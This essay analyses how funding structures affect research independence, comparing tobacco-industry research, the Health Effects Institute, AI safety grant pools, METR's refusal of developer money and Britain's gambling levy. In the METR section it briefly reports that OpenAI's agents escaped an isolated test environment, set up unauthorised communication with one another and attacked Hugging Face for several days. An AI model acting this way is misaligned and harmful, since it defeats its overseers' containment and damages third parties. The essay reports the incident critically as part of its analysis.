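The Council for Tobacco Research also had a board of scientists, and it became part of a corporate deception that lasted decades. In December 1953, after experiments showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954 they announced in newspapers across the country that they would fund research into smoking and health. The body they created took the name Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

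The Council's first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who had been president of the University of Michigan and had run a national cancer charity. A Scientific Advisory Board of established researchers judged the grant applications. The grants went mostly to universities and hospitals, and grantees could generally publish what they found. The Council spent more than $300 million over its lifetime.

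The choice of topics already served the companies, so they did not need to corrupt this process. Most of the board's grants paid for general work on cancer, heredity, the immune system, and heart and lung disease. Much of it was good science, but little tested what cigarettes did to smokers. For decades, the companies cited the programme as proof that they were looking for the truth and that the question was still open, long after the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

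K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists whom the Council for Tobacco Research was funding in 1989. More than 90% of those who answered believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, disease. So the money had not bought their opinions, but it had paid able people to study something else, and their employers' names made the programme respectable.

From 1966 the companies' lawyers ran a second stream of money called "special projects". Law firms looked for scientists whose work or testimony might help the companies in court or before Congress. The companies' lawyers approved the projects without review by the Scientific Advisory Board, and the Council's staff handled the payments. The scientists could still name the Council as their funder, so readers of their papers couldn't tell that lawyers had picked the projects. *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's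 External Research Program* (1995), by Lisa Bero and colleagues, describes the lawyers' role, based on leaked papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson.

The Council also bought some studies by contract, and it sometimes put direct pressure on the researchers who did them. Freddy Homburger, who ran a laboratory in Massachusetts, exposed hamsters to smoke in the early 1970s and found growths in the larynx that he regarded as cancer. He later said that Council representatives had pressed him not to use the word "cancer" in his paper and had warned him that he would get no more money if he did.

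The cigarette companies agreed to close the Council as part of their 1998 settlements with the American states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had defrauded the public about smoking for half a century and had used the Council to help do it.

### Where the two bodies differed

Comparing who controlled each decision shows why a scientific board was not enough.

| Control point | HEI | The Council's board grants | The Council's special projects |
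|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Board and committees, after consulting both payers | Researchers, within a programme that the industry set up | Industry lawyers |
| Researcher | Research committee, by open competition | Scientific Advisory Board | Industry lawyers |
| Method | Researcher, under the research committee | Researcher | Researcher, often with lawyers' advice |
| Publication | HEI, which publishes every result with a critique; the researcher may publish too | Researcher | Varied; lawyers could discourage it |
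| Renewal of a project | Research committee | Scientific Advisory Board | Industry lawyers |
| The body's own income | EPA and vehicle makers | Cigarette companies only | Cigarette companies only |
| Access | Polluted air and engines on sale are open to anyone; health data need permission | Cigarettes on sale are open to anyone; company research stayed secret | Same |

The Council's rules on researchers, methods and publication for its board grants were close to HEI's. The main differences were the research topics and who else paid. The cigarette companies had no regulator as a co-funder to ask why so little of the money went to research on smoking. HEI's five-year plan has to satisfy an agency that shares the funding and may later use the results to regulate the companies paying the rest.

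Rules that keep donors out of grant selection protect research only if they apply to every grant. An intermediary that accepts earmarked money should send it through the same committees as its other funds, as HEI does for its energy work, or at least publish the resulting work under another name. Publishing a list of all grants, with the person or committee that approved each, would have exposed the Council's special projects early.

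The 1977 law also already required HEI's companies to test their emissions, and HEI offered them a more credible way to do it. The cigarette companies had no such duty and gained from every year in which the question seemed open, and good rules can't do much when a funder doesn't want an answer.

### The Alignment Project

The largest example in AI is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched in July 2025. It funds work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their users and developers intend. Governments and foundations pay into it, as do companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Its funding grew from £15 million at launch to £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

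More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied in the first round. The institute assessed every short proposal for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the quality of the team, and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Each worked with an assigned "research sponsor" to improve the plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. The winners include LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is trying to build an AI system that is safe by design, and a group of economists at Yale and MIT who study incentives and information.

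In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says its contribution does not "create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process". The claim is plausible because experts had already reviewed the proposals when OpenAI joined, and its money paid for more projects from the same pool. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant.

The project's rules give donors more room than OpenAI says it used. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a panel "independent of assigned Research Sponsors" makes the final assessment. Research sponsors are the experts who help applicants with their proposals, so this rule does not require independence from donors. The guidance also allows each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. Funders other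 than the British government may also attach their own terms to a grant, according to the institute's *How to apply*. Whether any company scored an application or added a condition in the first round is not public. HEI's rules would not have allowed a company to score applications, and the AI Security Institute could easily rule out both practices for company donors.

The research is also less threatening to its donors than air pollution studies were to carmakers. The project funds new methods for making AI systems safe, which any developer could use, and one of its criteria is how the research fits "industry or regulatory needs". A developer loses nothing if a mathematician proves a discouraging theorem about oversight. A study of whether a developer followed its own safety policy would be a harder test of the arrangement, but the project's remit doesn't call for one.

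The project's future is uncertain. When the institute announced the 60 grants, it said that the next round would open in the summer. By August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. The institute gave no reason there, and nothing suggests that a donor's displeasure played a part. Still, a pool with 16 named backers can pause as easily as a single funder, which is a problem for any researcher who planned two years of work around a second round.

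### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The four companies had just founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, but they chose the Meridian Institute to hand out the money instead. Meridian is a nonprofit that specialises in running collaborations between organisations (Meridian Institute, *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund*, 2023).

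The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described Meridian as an independent administrator. The fund had an advisory committee and would make results public. It limited research to model versions that developers had already deployed. This kept grantees out of disputes over confidential systems, but it also excluded the most capable internal models, which embedded evaluators have now begun to examine.

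In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum then began managing the fund itself, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. So a body founded by the company donors now administers the money. The Forum has said it will spend what remains on narrowly defined projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 grantees who were chosen from over 100 proposals and shared more than $5 million. The calls for proposals went out in late 2024, when Meridian still ran the fund, so Meridian may have made some or all of the choices. The projects look reasonable, and include tests of whether AI agents can help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and automated monitors for scheming.

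Three of the grantees, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, also evaluate models for developers. Apollo's rules forbid it from taking grants from organisations it evaluates, and the fund's donors include companies whose models it has tested. Whether the grant breaks that rule depends on how well the intermediary separates the donors from the recipient. With Meridian choosing the grantees, Apollo could fairly say that it had not in effect taken the companies' money. If the Forum chooses them, that claim is harder to defend, even if nobody at a member company comments on an application.

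This could have happened without any donor planning it. Meridian was a contractor, so when it closed, the money went back to the people who had hired it. HEI is a separate corporation with its own board, so its president can leave or a sponsor can drop out without the carmakers taking over the selection of studies. The AI Safety Fund needed a successor clause naming another independent administrator or a panel to appoint one.

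The fund's small size is also a problem. It has held just over $10 million since 2023, about a hundredth of what Anthropic expects to put into its deal with Accenture, though that deal probably covers more than research. Industry sponsors give HEI about half the fund's total every year.

### When donors can leave

Critics of intermediaries object that the fear of losing the next contract only moves from the researcher to the intermediary, whose donors can always stop paying. Its staff may avoid proposals that would upset a sponsor, and because rejected proposals are confidential, nobody outside would notice. HEI had net assets of $5.9 million in June 2025 and had spent $15.7 million in the preceding year, so its savings would have covered less than five months of spending, even if donors had placed no restrictions on them.

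Defenders reply that leaving can hurt a sponsor's reputation. Around two dozen vehicle and engine makers support HEI, and if one withdrew just after an adverse report, people would suspect that the report was the reason. But a sponsor can avoid this by waiting until its commitment ends and then giving less, which is harder to connect with any one study. The intermediary therefore needs arrangements that make it slow for sponsors to leave and limit the harm when one does. Three are common, and each has a drawback.

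**Multi-year pledges.** Suppose five companies each give an intermediary $2 million a year. If they pledge five years at a time, an angry donor can't cut its funding until the term ends. But if all five pledges expire together, the whole $10 million comes up for renewal at once, and staff have the most reason to avoid offending donors in the final year. If one pledge expires each year instead, no more than a fifth of the income is up for renewal at any time. HEI's plan and funding come up for renewal together every five years, which Greenbaum presented as a chance to refresh the research, but this also concentrates the risk. A pledge also protects the intermediary only if it can be enforced, as the University of California researchers found. Companies can solve this by paying the full sum into a separate account at the start.

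Adding public money to company money brings in a funder that may want the opposite answer from the firms. But strict matching, in which the government pays one dollar for each company dollar, makes a company's exit more damaging. In the example above, the government would add $10 million. If one company withdrew its $2 million, the government would withdraw $2 million as well, and the researchers would lose $4 million. A fixed public contribution avoids this. HEI's industry income barely changed when the EPA's grants fell, so in practice industry and the EPA have not matched each other dollar for dollar, which has probably kept the core programme running.

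A 20% cap on any one donor's share means that an intermediary needs at least five donors, and no single donor can force it to close by leaving. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the Alignment Project's total, just over such a cap. But if five donors give 20% each and one withdraws, the other four each hold 25%, and a strict rule would make the intermediary refuse money just when it was short. A cap on the industry's combined share can do even more harm. If HEI had limited the companies to half its core funding in 2025, it could have accepted only $2.2 million from them to match the EPA's $2.2 million, and its core income from the two would have been $4.4 million instead of $7.5 million. A cap measured over five years, with time to find a replacement, would be more sensible.

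For AI research, the number of donors matters less than how similar they are. Frontier developers compete, but they share an interest in avoiding some kinds of findings, and like Transluce's donors they could all run short of money at once. Five developers giving 20% each would satisfy a cap on single donors but still leave an intermediary dependent on one industry's willingness to give. Caps therefore work best alongside a funder outside the industry whose money doesn't depend on what the developers give.

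None of these arrangements requires companies to keep contributing once their pledges end. Carmakers that stopped funding HEI would still have faced a regulator with powers over their emissions and a law on emissions testing. A developer that stops paying into the AI Safety Fund faces no comparable duty, so its support depends on its goodwill unless a legislature makes payment compulsory.

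## The case for taking no money from the firms

Some organisations never take a company's money, which removes the risk that the company will stop paying. METR has never accepted funding from an AI company, and some research groups critical of the technology industry also refuse it. Medical journals took a similar position on tobacco. In 2010, *PLoS Medicine* stopped publishing research paid for by cigarette companies, and the *BMJ* did the same in 2013.

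### Why refuse

A policy of taking no company money can be stated in one sentence, and a single cheque would break it. Judging whether safeguards protect researchers is harder. For the Health Effects Institute, it means understanding two committees, a board and a five-year plan, and for OpenAI's contracts, it means interpreting clauses published only as excerpts. Few people will do either, so when researchers take company money under good safeguards, most of the public has to trust someone else's word that the safeguards work. The *BMJ*'s refusal to publish tobacco-funded research similarly means its editors don't have to decide which of those papers are sound.

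Refusing the firms' money also means they can't threaten to withdraw it, and it improves the evaluator's bargaining position. If a developer demands approval over publication, a paid evaluator who refuses loses both the fee and the chance to examine the model, while one with other funding loses only the chance to examine the model.

Refusing the money also keeps a firm from benefiting from the researcher's reputation. If scientists had refused grants from the Council for Tobacco Research, the cigarette companies would not have gained the respectability that came with the scientists' names.

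But a ban also excludes good research. A strict one would have ruled out HEI's check of the fine-particle studies, because carmakers helped pay for it. Supporters of a ban can accept that loss if someone else will pay for the missing research, as governments and health charities did for tobacco. It is much less clear whether anyone will do so for AI on the scale required, and METR is the best test so far.

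### METR's rules and finances

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years at OpenAI. She left partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became independent in 2023.

METR does not accept compensation for assessing the risks of frontier models, according to its *Featured Research*. That covers tests of individual models, reviews of the developers' own risk reports, and investigations of incidents. METR has also not accepted any other funding from AI companies. It refuses donations made "by or at the direction of" frontier developers' employees. Without the words "at the direction of", an employee could ask a foundation or a relative to give the money. Some employers also match their staff's charitable gifts, so an employee's donation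 can bring company money with it.

METR used to be less strict. In a fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently from 2025, it said it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Transluce, with 38% of its revenue from such donors, would have met that limit. Under METR's present rule, Transluce would have to refuse all of that money.

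METR relies on many donors instead of company money. They include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED that gave METR its first large institutional grant, and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. Pooled funds, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute also contribute. Under a contract that provides a small part of its income, METR advises the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models, on how to assess the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

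Donors may pay METR's $71 million in commitments over several years, so the figure is not directly comparable with the $13.6 million METR received in 2024. But even spread over four years, the new money would come to nearly $18 million a year, more than METR received in 2024. METR's *Updates* page lists the work this will pay for, including risk assessments, tests of developers' systems for monitoring their own AI agents, and investigations of incidents.

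One such investigation was METR's unpaid work on the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had escaped an isolated test environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and carried out an attack lasting several days. CNBC reported that OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to work on a report about the incident. So refusing a developer's money need not stop it from asking for help, even after a serious embarrassment.

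But METR refuses only the developers' money, and it accepts free use of their models. A New York Times profile, reprinted in The Indian Express as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, described the free computing credits as coming "in exchange for" help with testing. If so, the credits look a little like payment in kind, although METR discloses them and can't spend them on salaries.

### Companies, employees, investors

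An organisation that refuses industry money has to decide whose money counts as industry money. Some organisations refuse only money from the companies themselves.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, has refused corporate money since 2022. Its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, were working at Microsoft and Google when they set it up, and both companies supported it in its early years. A ban on corporate donations doesn't by itself rule out gifts from people who became rich working at Google.

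Timnit Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after she lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. She wanted the institute to work outside the influence of large technology companies, and it opened with about $3.7 million from foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. Gebru did not think foundations solved the whole problem. In the Guardian that month, she argued that the same people should not set the agendas of big technology companies, research, government and nonprofits, and she called for public investment in alternatives.

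AI Now and DAIR can refuse company money more easily than METR can. AI Now mostly analyses policy and markets. DAIR has supported projects such as the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which people who label data for AI systems study their own workplaces. Neither kind of work needs access to an unreleased model or a team of engineers who could get jobs at OpenAI.

FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that researches the safety and robustness of AI systems, is closer to METR in its subject but has a different policy. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the AI Safety Fund, which frontier developers helped to create, among the main sources of its 2025 commitments. FAR.AI presents its mix of funders as a source of independence because it can survive the loss of one. Having several funders is a reasonable way to protect a budget, but to judge FAR.AI's independence, outsiders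 have to know how the AI Safety Fund chooses its grantees, which they would not need to know if FAR.AI refused the money.

| Organisation | Policy on industry money | What it still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses company money and gifts by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees | Free model use |
| AI Now Institute | Refuses corporate money | Foundation grants |
| DAIR | Set up to work outside big technology companies' influence | Foundation grants |
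| Transluce | Refuses money that brings editorial control or rules out a line of inquiry | Unrestricted gifts from developers' employees |
| Apollo Research | Refuses grants and investment from organisations it evaluates | Evaluation fees from the same organisations |
| FAR.AI | Accepts company money that reaches it through a pooled fund | Grants from the AI Safety Fund |

Apollo and Transluce have nearly opposite rules. Apollo's rule makes sense if a fee pays for a defined piece of work and a gift creates a vaguer obligation. Transluce's rule makes sense if the conditions attached to money matter more than where it came from. Both are defensible, so "no industry money" seems to have no single natural meaning, and an organisation that uses the phrase should say what it covers.

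METR's rule on donations covers employees but does not mention shareholders, so a wealthy investor in Anthropic who has never worked there could give. An employee might also give to a general AI safety fund whose managers then send some of the money to METR. Whether that breaks the rule depends on how METR interprets "made by". Donations through the website Every.org reach METR in batches, according to METR's *Why donate?*, so enforcing the rule on those donations depends on donors being honest or on the platform passing on their names. METR's refusal of company cheques is therefore much easier to check than its refusal of employees' gifts.

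### Former employees and waiting periods

People who have left a developer fall between these categories. They may still hold its shares, have friends there or hope to return. METR's staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) mentions this alongside critics' doubts about METR's independence.

A ban on former employees would be a mistake because they often know what to investigate. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of the most openly critical employees at OpenAI. Gebru and Whittaker both became known for criticising Google while they worked there. A permanent ban would have kept all three out of the organisations they founded.

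Some gambling researchers have proposed a temporary bar instead. Researchers in Britain used to apply for grants to charities such as GambleAware, which were funded by voluntary donations from betting companies. In 2025 a compulsory levy replaced that system, and a government research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), began distributing part of the proceeds. Some academics wanted UKRI to impose a bar of at least three years on anyone GambleAware or similar bodies had funded. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, said that a five-year delay was generally good practice in fields where profits had funded research into harm, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* (2025).

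Her reasoning concerned ideas more than money. She thought that years of research on "problem gamblers" and "responsible gambling" had framed the subject in a way that suited the industry, by focusing on what was wrong with the gambler. Researchers who had built their careers on those topics would probably keep asking the same questions with public money. A waiting period gives people with other questions a chance to win grants first.

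Researchers would also think harder about accepting a company grant if doing so made them ineligible for public grants until 2031. But this works only if the public grants are large enough that researchers want to stay eligible for them. In a field with little money of either kind, this restriction would mainly push people out.

John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, objected that excluding everyone who had received GambleAware money would make it impossible for nearly all established scholars to continue. He found it hard to think of any gambling researcher who had never received it. UKRI did not adopt the ban, saying that peer review and its conflict-of-interest procedures would deal with any undue influence. McAlaney is right that a retroactive rule punishes people for taking the only money on offer. A fairer rule would count only money accepted after an alternative became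 available.

A five-year rule on money, applied to AI in October 2026, would exclude FAR.AI until at least 2030 and AI Now until about 2027. If it also covered employment, Barnes, who left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, could not evaluate OpenAI until the summer of 2027. Five years is a long time in AI. In October 2021 OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and a researcher who had stayed away from every developer since then would have missed most of the methods evaluators now need to understand.

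A narrower rule seems better for AI, one that lets people work on any company except those where they have a conflict. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from the AI publication Transformer, offers a model from journalism. Transformer does not let a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company cover that company directly, but the reporter may write about its competitors or the wider industry if the conflict is disclosed. Staff may not own individual shares in companies that Transformer covers.

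Evaluation organizations also need a rule for departing staff, because employees may hope for a job at a developer even if their organization refuses its money. American audit law addresses a similar problem by barring an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. Evaluation staff could likewise promise not to join a developer for a year after assessing it.

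### Competing with the developers for staff

The most practical objection to refusing the firms' money is that evaluators need to hire the same people as the companies they study. In the fundraising appeal, Barnes explains that METR's job includes checking developers' arguments that their models are safe. These arguments increasingly depend on details of how a company trained a model and what protections it added, so METR needs staff who work at the forefront of safety research, and it has to compete directly with the labs for them. At the time, she saw a shortage of good researchers and engineers as the main limit on METR's work, and fundraising as one limit on hiring, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering".

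Developers can raise an evaluator's costs even if they don't fund it. Whenever they raise their employees' pay, METR needs more money from its donors to keep the same number of staff.

METR has responded by offering high salaries for a nonprofit. Its *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI labs, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites a Business Insider report of job postings offering up to $503,000. METR had around 35 employees at the time. If all of them earned that much, which they surely don't, salaries would cost about $17.6 million a year, and the $71 million would cover roughly four years of pay. But senior researchers at AI developers often get more in shares than in base salary. A nonprofit cannot offer shares, which have made many lab employees rich.

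By 2026 Barnes described the problem differently. She told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funding but was struggling to hire enough researchers, and that the constraint was talent rather than money. This weakens the objection for METR itself. If METR has enough money but too few suitable applicants, it gives up little by refusing fees from OpenAI.

Smaller groups may find it harder than METR to refuse company money. METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested it by name as an outside evaluator, so donors will find it easily. A new group with five staff and no reputation may have to choose between a developer's contract and closing. If every evaluator refused company money, they would all be asking the same donors at once. Ten evaluators with METR's hypothetical payroll would need $176 million a year for salaries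 alone, which donors could probably provide for a while but might not sustain.

### A few donors in place of a few firms

Critics also object that refusing the firms' money may only replace dependence on a few companies with dependence on a few foundations. METR lists many supporters but not how much each gives. If two or three provide most of the money, losing one could hurt METR as badly as losing a large client would hurt Apollo. Transluce's published percentages are more informative, though less reassuring.

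The donors also overlap. Schmidt Sciences supports both METR and FAR.AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to both. Coefficient Giving, another of FAR.AI's main supporters, also funds Epoch AI. A change of priorities at one foundation could therefore reduce funding for several evaluators in the same year, whatever their policies on company money.

The usual reply is that a foundation has no product to protect. The Packard Foundation loses no sales if METR reports that a model is dangerous, so a donor's power to withdraw funding does not normally push findings in the developer's favour the way a company's can. This difference is smaller where donors hold shares in the developers. METR could strengthen its case by publishing each large donor's share of its income. Readers could then check how much it depends on each donor as easily as they can check that it refuses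 the developers' money.

The remaining cost falls on the donors. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR's donors paid its staff to find out what had happened, and OpenAI got an outside investigation for free. A carmaker that pays into HEI, by contrast, bears some of the cost of studying its own pollution. Refusing the firms' money protects the researcher, but it also subsidizes the firms, and the subsidy grows with the number of incidents to investigate.

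## The case for public money raised by tax or levy

A levy makes firms pay for research that donors would otherwise have to fund, without giving the firms a say in how the money is spent. The law sets a compulsory charge on an industry, a public body collects it, and researchers apply to a public funder for grants. The proceeds are reserved for a stated purpose. An ordinary tax could pay for the same research, but tax money usually goes into general revenue, where research on gambling or AI competes with hospitals and schools in every budget.

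### What compulsion changes

Under a levy, a formula sets the payment, so a firm cannot withdraw money to punish a study or give more to reward one. A British bookmaker's opinion of a study of betting adverts doesn't change what it owes the next October, and it risks its licence if it doesn't pay, according to Amusement Network's *Concern Over Statutory RET Levy* (2025).

Making payment compulsory also stops free riding. If four of five rivals fund research voluntarily, the fifth has lower costs and still shares in any public trust the research brings. The other four may then reconsider paying.

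Having an established public funder choose the studies matters just as much. UKRI, which distributes the research share of Britain's gambling levy, spends more than £8 billion a year across all subjects. Gambling accounts for well under 1% of that, so UKRI would lose very little of its budget if the gambling industry disappeared. The Health Effects Institute would lose a much larger share if carmakers did. UKRI also already has reviewers and conflict-of-interest procedures, which a new intermediary would have to put in place.

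The main drawback is that a levy needs politicians to act. The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers the power to charge gambling firms a levy, but no government used it until April 2025.

### Britain's voluntary payments

In the meantime the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, required every licensed operator to give something each year to organisations working on gambling harm. It had no power to set the amount, so some gave far more than others. UK ministers concluded in the *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) that many did not pay their fair share. The four largest operators provided the vast majority of the money.

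Firms could also choose who received the money. In June 2020 the five largest members of the industry's trade association announced that they would give £100 million to GambleAware, the charity that commissioned most gambling research and treatment. When they first promised the money in 2019, they had planned for a different charity to distribute it. According to Wise (2020), in *Gambling*, more than 50 academics called for a compulsory levy because the voluntary system gave the industry too much influence over the spending.

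GambleAware's chief executive, Zoë Osmond, rejected the charge, telling a parliamentary committee in 2025 that the industry had "absolutely no input at any stage" of the charity's research, according to Vixio's *GambleAware's Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* (2025). That may well be true, but firms that decide how much to give, and to whom, can influence a charity without commenting on any study.

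The arrangement probably did the most damage by keeping researchers away. John McAlaney, a Bournemouth psychologist who opposed a ban on past recipients of GambleAware money, told Times Higher Education that some of his colleagues would "never go near" gambling research because of the risk to their reputations.

Public funders did little to fill the gap. In 2024, the UK government calculated that the research councils had awarded about £3 million for gambling research since 2019, while GambleAware spent about £9 million on research in 2022–23 alone. The government thought a lack of interested academics was a bigger obstacle than a lack of council money. More money would therefore help only if it also made the field respectable to academics.

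### How the gambling levy works

Operators pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, the stakes they take minus the winnings they pay out. An online casino that takes £100 million in bets and pays out £90 million has a yield of £10 million, so at 1.1% it owes £110,000. The levy is based on the previous year's yield, which operators already report to the regulator, and is due by 1 October. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* gives the rates.

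| Type of licence | Annual charge |
|---|---|
| Online operators and gambling software | 1.1% of yield |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% of yield |
| On-course bookmakers, bingo halls and adult gaming centres | 0.2% of yield |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and gaming-machine suppliers | 0.1% of yield |
| Charity and local authority lotteries | 0.1% of what remains after prizes and good causes |

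Online firms pay more because ministers accepted that some online products have higher rates of problem gambling and that gambling premises cost more to run. Public health groups wanted a stricter "polluter pays" approach, but the government replied that nobody yet knew enough about the harm to charge each firm for its share. The government also planned to exempt small operators, until it found that a threshold of £500,000 in yield would exempt about 80% of licensees. It now exempts only those that would owe £10 or less. The National Lottery, which operates under separate legislation, pays nothing.

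The Gambling Commission collects the levy. The government had forecast £90 million to £100 million a year, but the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half of the proceeds go to treatment, through NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh authorities. Another 30% goes to prevention, and is spent by the English public health office and the Scottish and Welsh governments. The other 20% is for research. UKRI distributes most of it, and the Gambling Commission has its own levy-funded research budget of £2.8 million in 2026–27.

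Research received £22.1 million in 2025–26, according to UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. That is about 18% of the first year's receipts, slightly below the promised 20%, but more than twice what GambleAware spent on research in 2022–23. UKRI expects £20 million to £25 million a year until 2030.

UKRI awards the money through open competitions with expert review. It first funded 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, then 19 partnerships between universities and other organisations. It also funded a national evidence centre, which opened in May 2026. The universities of Glasgow, Sheffield and Swansea and King's College London run the centre, under Heather Wardle of Glasgow. A further competition offers three-year grants for projects costing up to £2 million, on any question about gambling harm.

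### Critics from both directions

Researchers complained to the BMJ that UKRI's June 2025 call for the evidence centre told businesses they were "eligible and encouraged" to apply as co-leaders. The BMJ's *Doomed to failure* (2025) reported their warning that industry influence put the new research at risk. Will Prochaska, who directs the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, told Times Higher Education that the research themes and the original conflict-of-interest policy "could have been written by the gambling industry". He objected to themes about what makes individuals vulnerable because they draw attention away from advertising and addictive products.

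UKRI answered that "industry" had meant any business, and it revised the call seven times in under two months. It has since adopted much stricter rules. Under its *Gambling harms research grants*, firms that pay the levy cannot host, receive or co-fund an award, and UKRI does not expect researchers to hold money from these firms and from the levy at the same time. Researchers may deal with the industry only with advance approval and for a limited purpose, such as obtaining data, and no firm may pay for or co-write the research.

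These rules cover only researchers' current funding. UKRI still refuses to impose a waiting period, so a researcher whose GambleAware grant ended last year can apply. The refusal will be harder to defend by 2030, when researchers will have been able to apply for public money for five years.

The industry has the opposite complaint. Dan Waugh, a partner at the sports and leisure advisory firm Regulus Partners, wrote in the Racing Post's *Get ready for a tidal wave of junk science* that many in betting feared the Glasgow centre would become "a propaganda machine for prohibition". He pointed out that Wardle has called for restrictions on betting, and complained that UKRI shuts out researchers who work with the industry but places no such limits on those who campaign against it. Wardle was also among the academics who called for the levy in 2020.

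Waugh is right that a researcher publicly committed to restricting gambling also has something to lose from an inconvenient result. But readers can allow for a public commitment, and no bookmaker can use money to influence it. UKRI could meet part of the complaint by requiring applicants to declare campaigning and advocacy as well as funding, and to publish their analysis plans before they see the data.

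The topics UKRI has funded so far give some support to Prochaska's worry. Of its 32 evidence reviews, only three have titles plainly about the industry's commercial conduct: one on marketing restrictions, one on sponsorship in sport and one on the "commercial determinants" of harm. Many more concern particular groups of people or their circumstances, such as older people, neurodivergent people, prisoners and people who sleep badly. Titles are crude evidence, and several of the larger partnerships do cover structural causes. But removing the firms from the selection process did not by itself turn the research towards their conduct, perhaps because most applicants built their careers under the old system.

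### Ministers and a single funder

Ministers have more influence over the programme than firms do. They set the research share at 20%, and the culture department and the Treasury approve the spending, with advice from a board of government departments. In 2024 the government said it wanted UKRI's programme to contribute to its "vision for the gambling sector". By 2030 it will review the whole system, including the split between research, prevention and treatment.

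At the Peers for Gambling Reform summit in 2025, the gambling minister, Baroness Twycross, promised "robust processes" against conflicts of interest, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling minister says levy board will prevent conflicts of interest*. Her answer dealt with influence from the industry and its past funding, but not from ministers. Ministers don't pick individual projects, but they could shrink the research share if the findings embarrassed them. A clause in the regulations fixing a minimum share for research would reduce that risk, but the regulations don't specify how to divide the money.

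The levy also ended GambleAware, which lost most of its income once firms had to pay the government and announced in July 2025 that it would close by March 2026. Its chair welcomed the new system. Charities that provided treatment were less happy, because many had relied on GambleAware's grants and now had to deal with the NHS, which had cut its own ties with GambleAware in 2022. For researchers, the levy replaced one dominant funder with another, so a scholar whose proposal UKRI rejects still has few other places to apply. UKRI is, however, a more credible funder than a charity that depended on industry donations.

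It is too early to know whether the levy has improved the evidence. A minister told Parliament that the government expected to publish its first annual report on the spending in summer 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Gambling*, 2026). Experience elsewhere is suggestive at best. *Treatment of harmful gambling*, a review of British research, noted that places with gambling levies or earmarked taxes, such as Australia, may have produced more studies of treatment. But it called for a proper international comparison, and Australia could differ from Britain in many other ways.

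### When income follows the industry

The budget for gambling research exceeded its forecast because people lost more money than expected, not because anyone in government decided the research needed more. Dawson (2026), in *Britain's gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026*, reported a 4.4% rise in the industry's total yield. If every part of the industry grew at that rate, the levy would bring in roughly £5 million more.

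Critics see a conflict of interest here, since those who study the harm get more money when the industry grows. The incentive is negligible for an individual researcher, because no study of betting shops will noticeably change next year's yield. It is much stronger for a treasury. Britain expected about £4 billion from betting and gaming duties in 2025–26, more than 30 times what the levy raised. Illinois collected a record $2.7 billion from gambling last year. In NPR Illinois' *Illinois tax revenue from gambling increased 19% last year* (2026), Adam Hoffer of the Tax Foundation, a policy nonprofit, said this put the state "in a weird position", wanting to discourage gambling while relying on the revenue.

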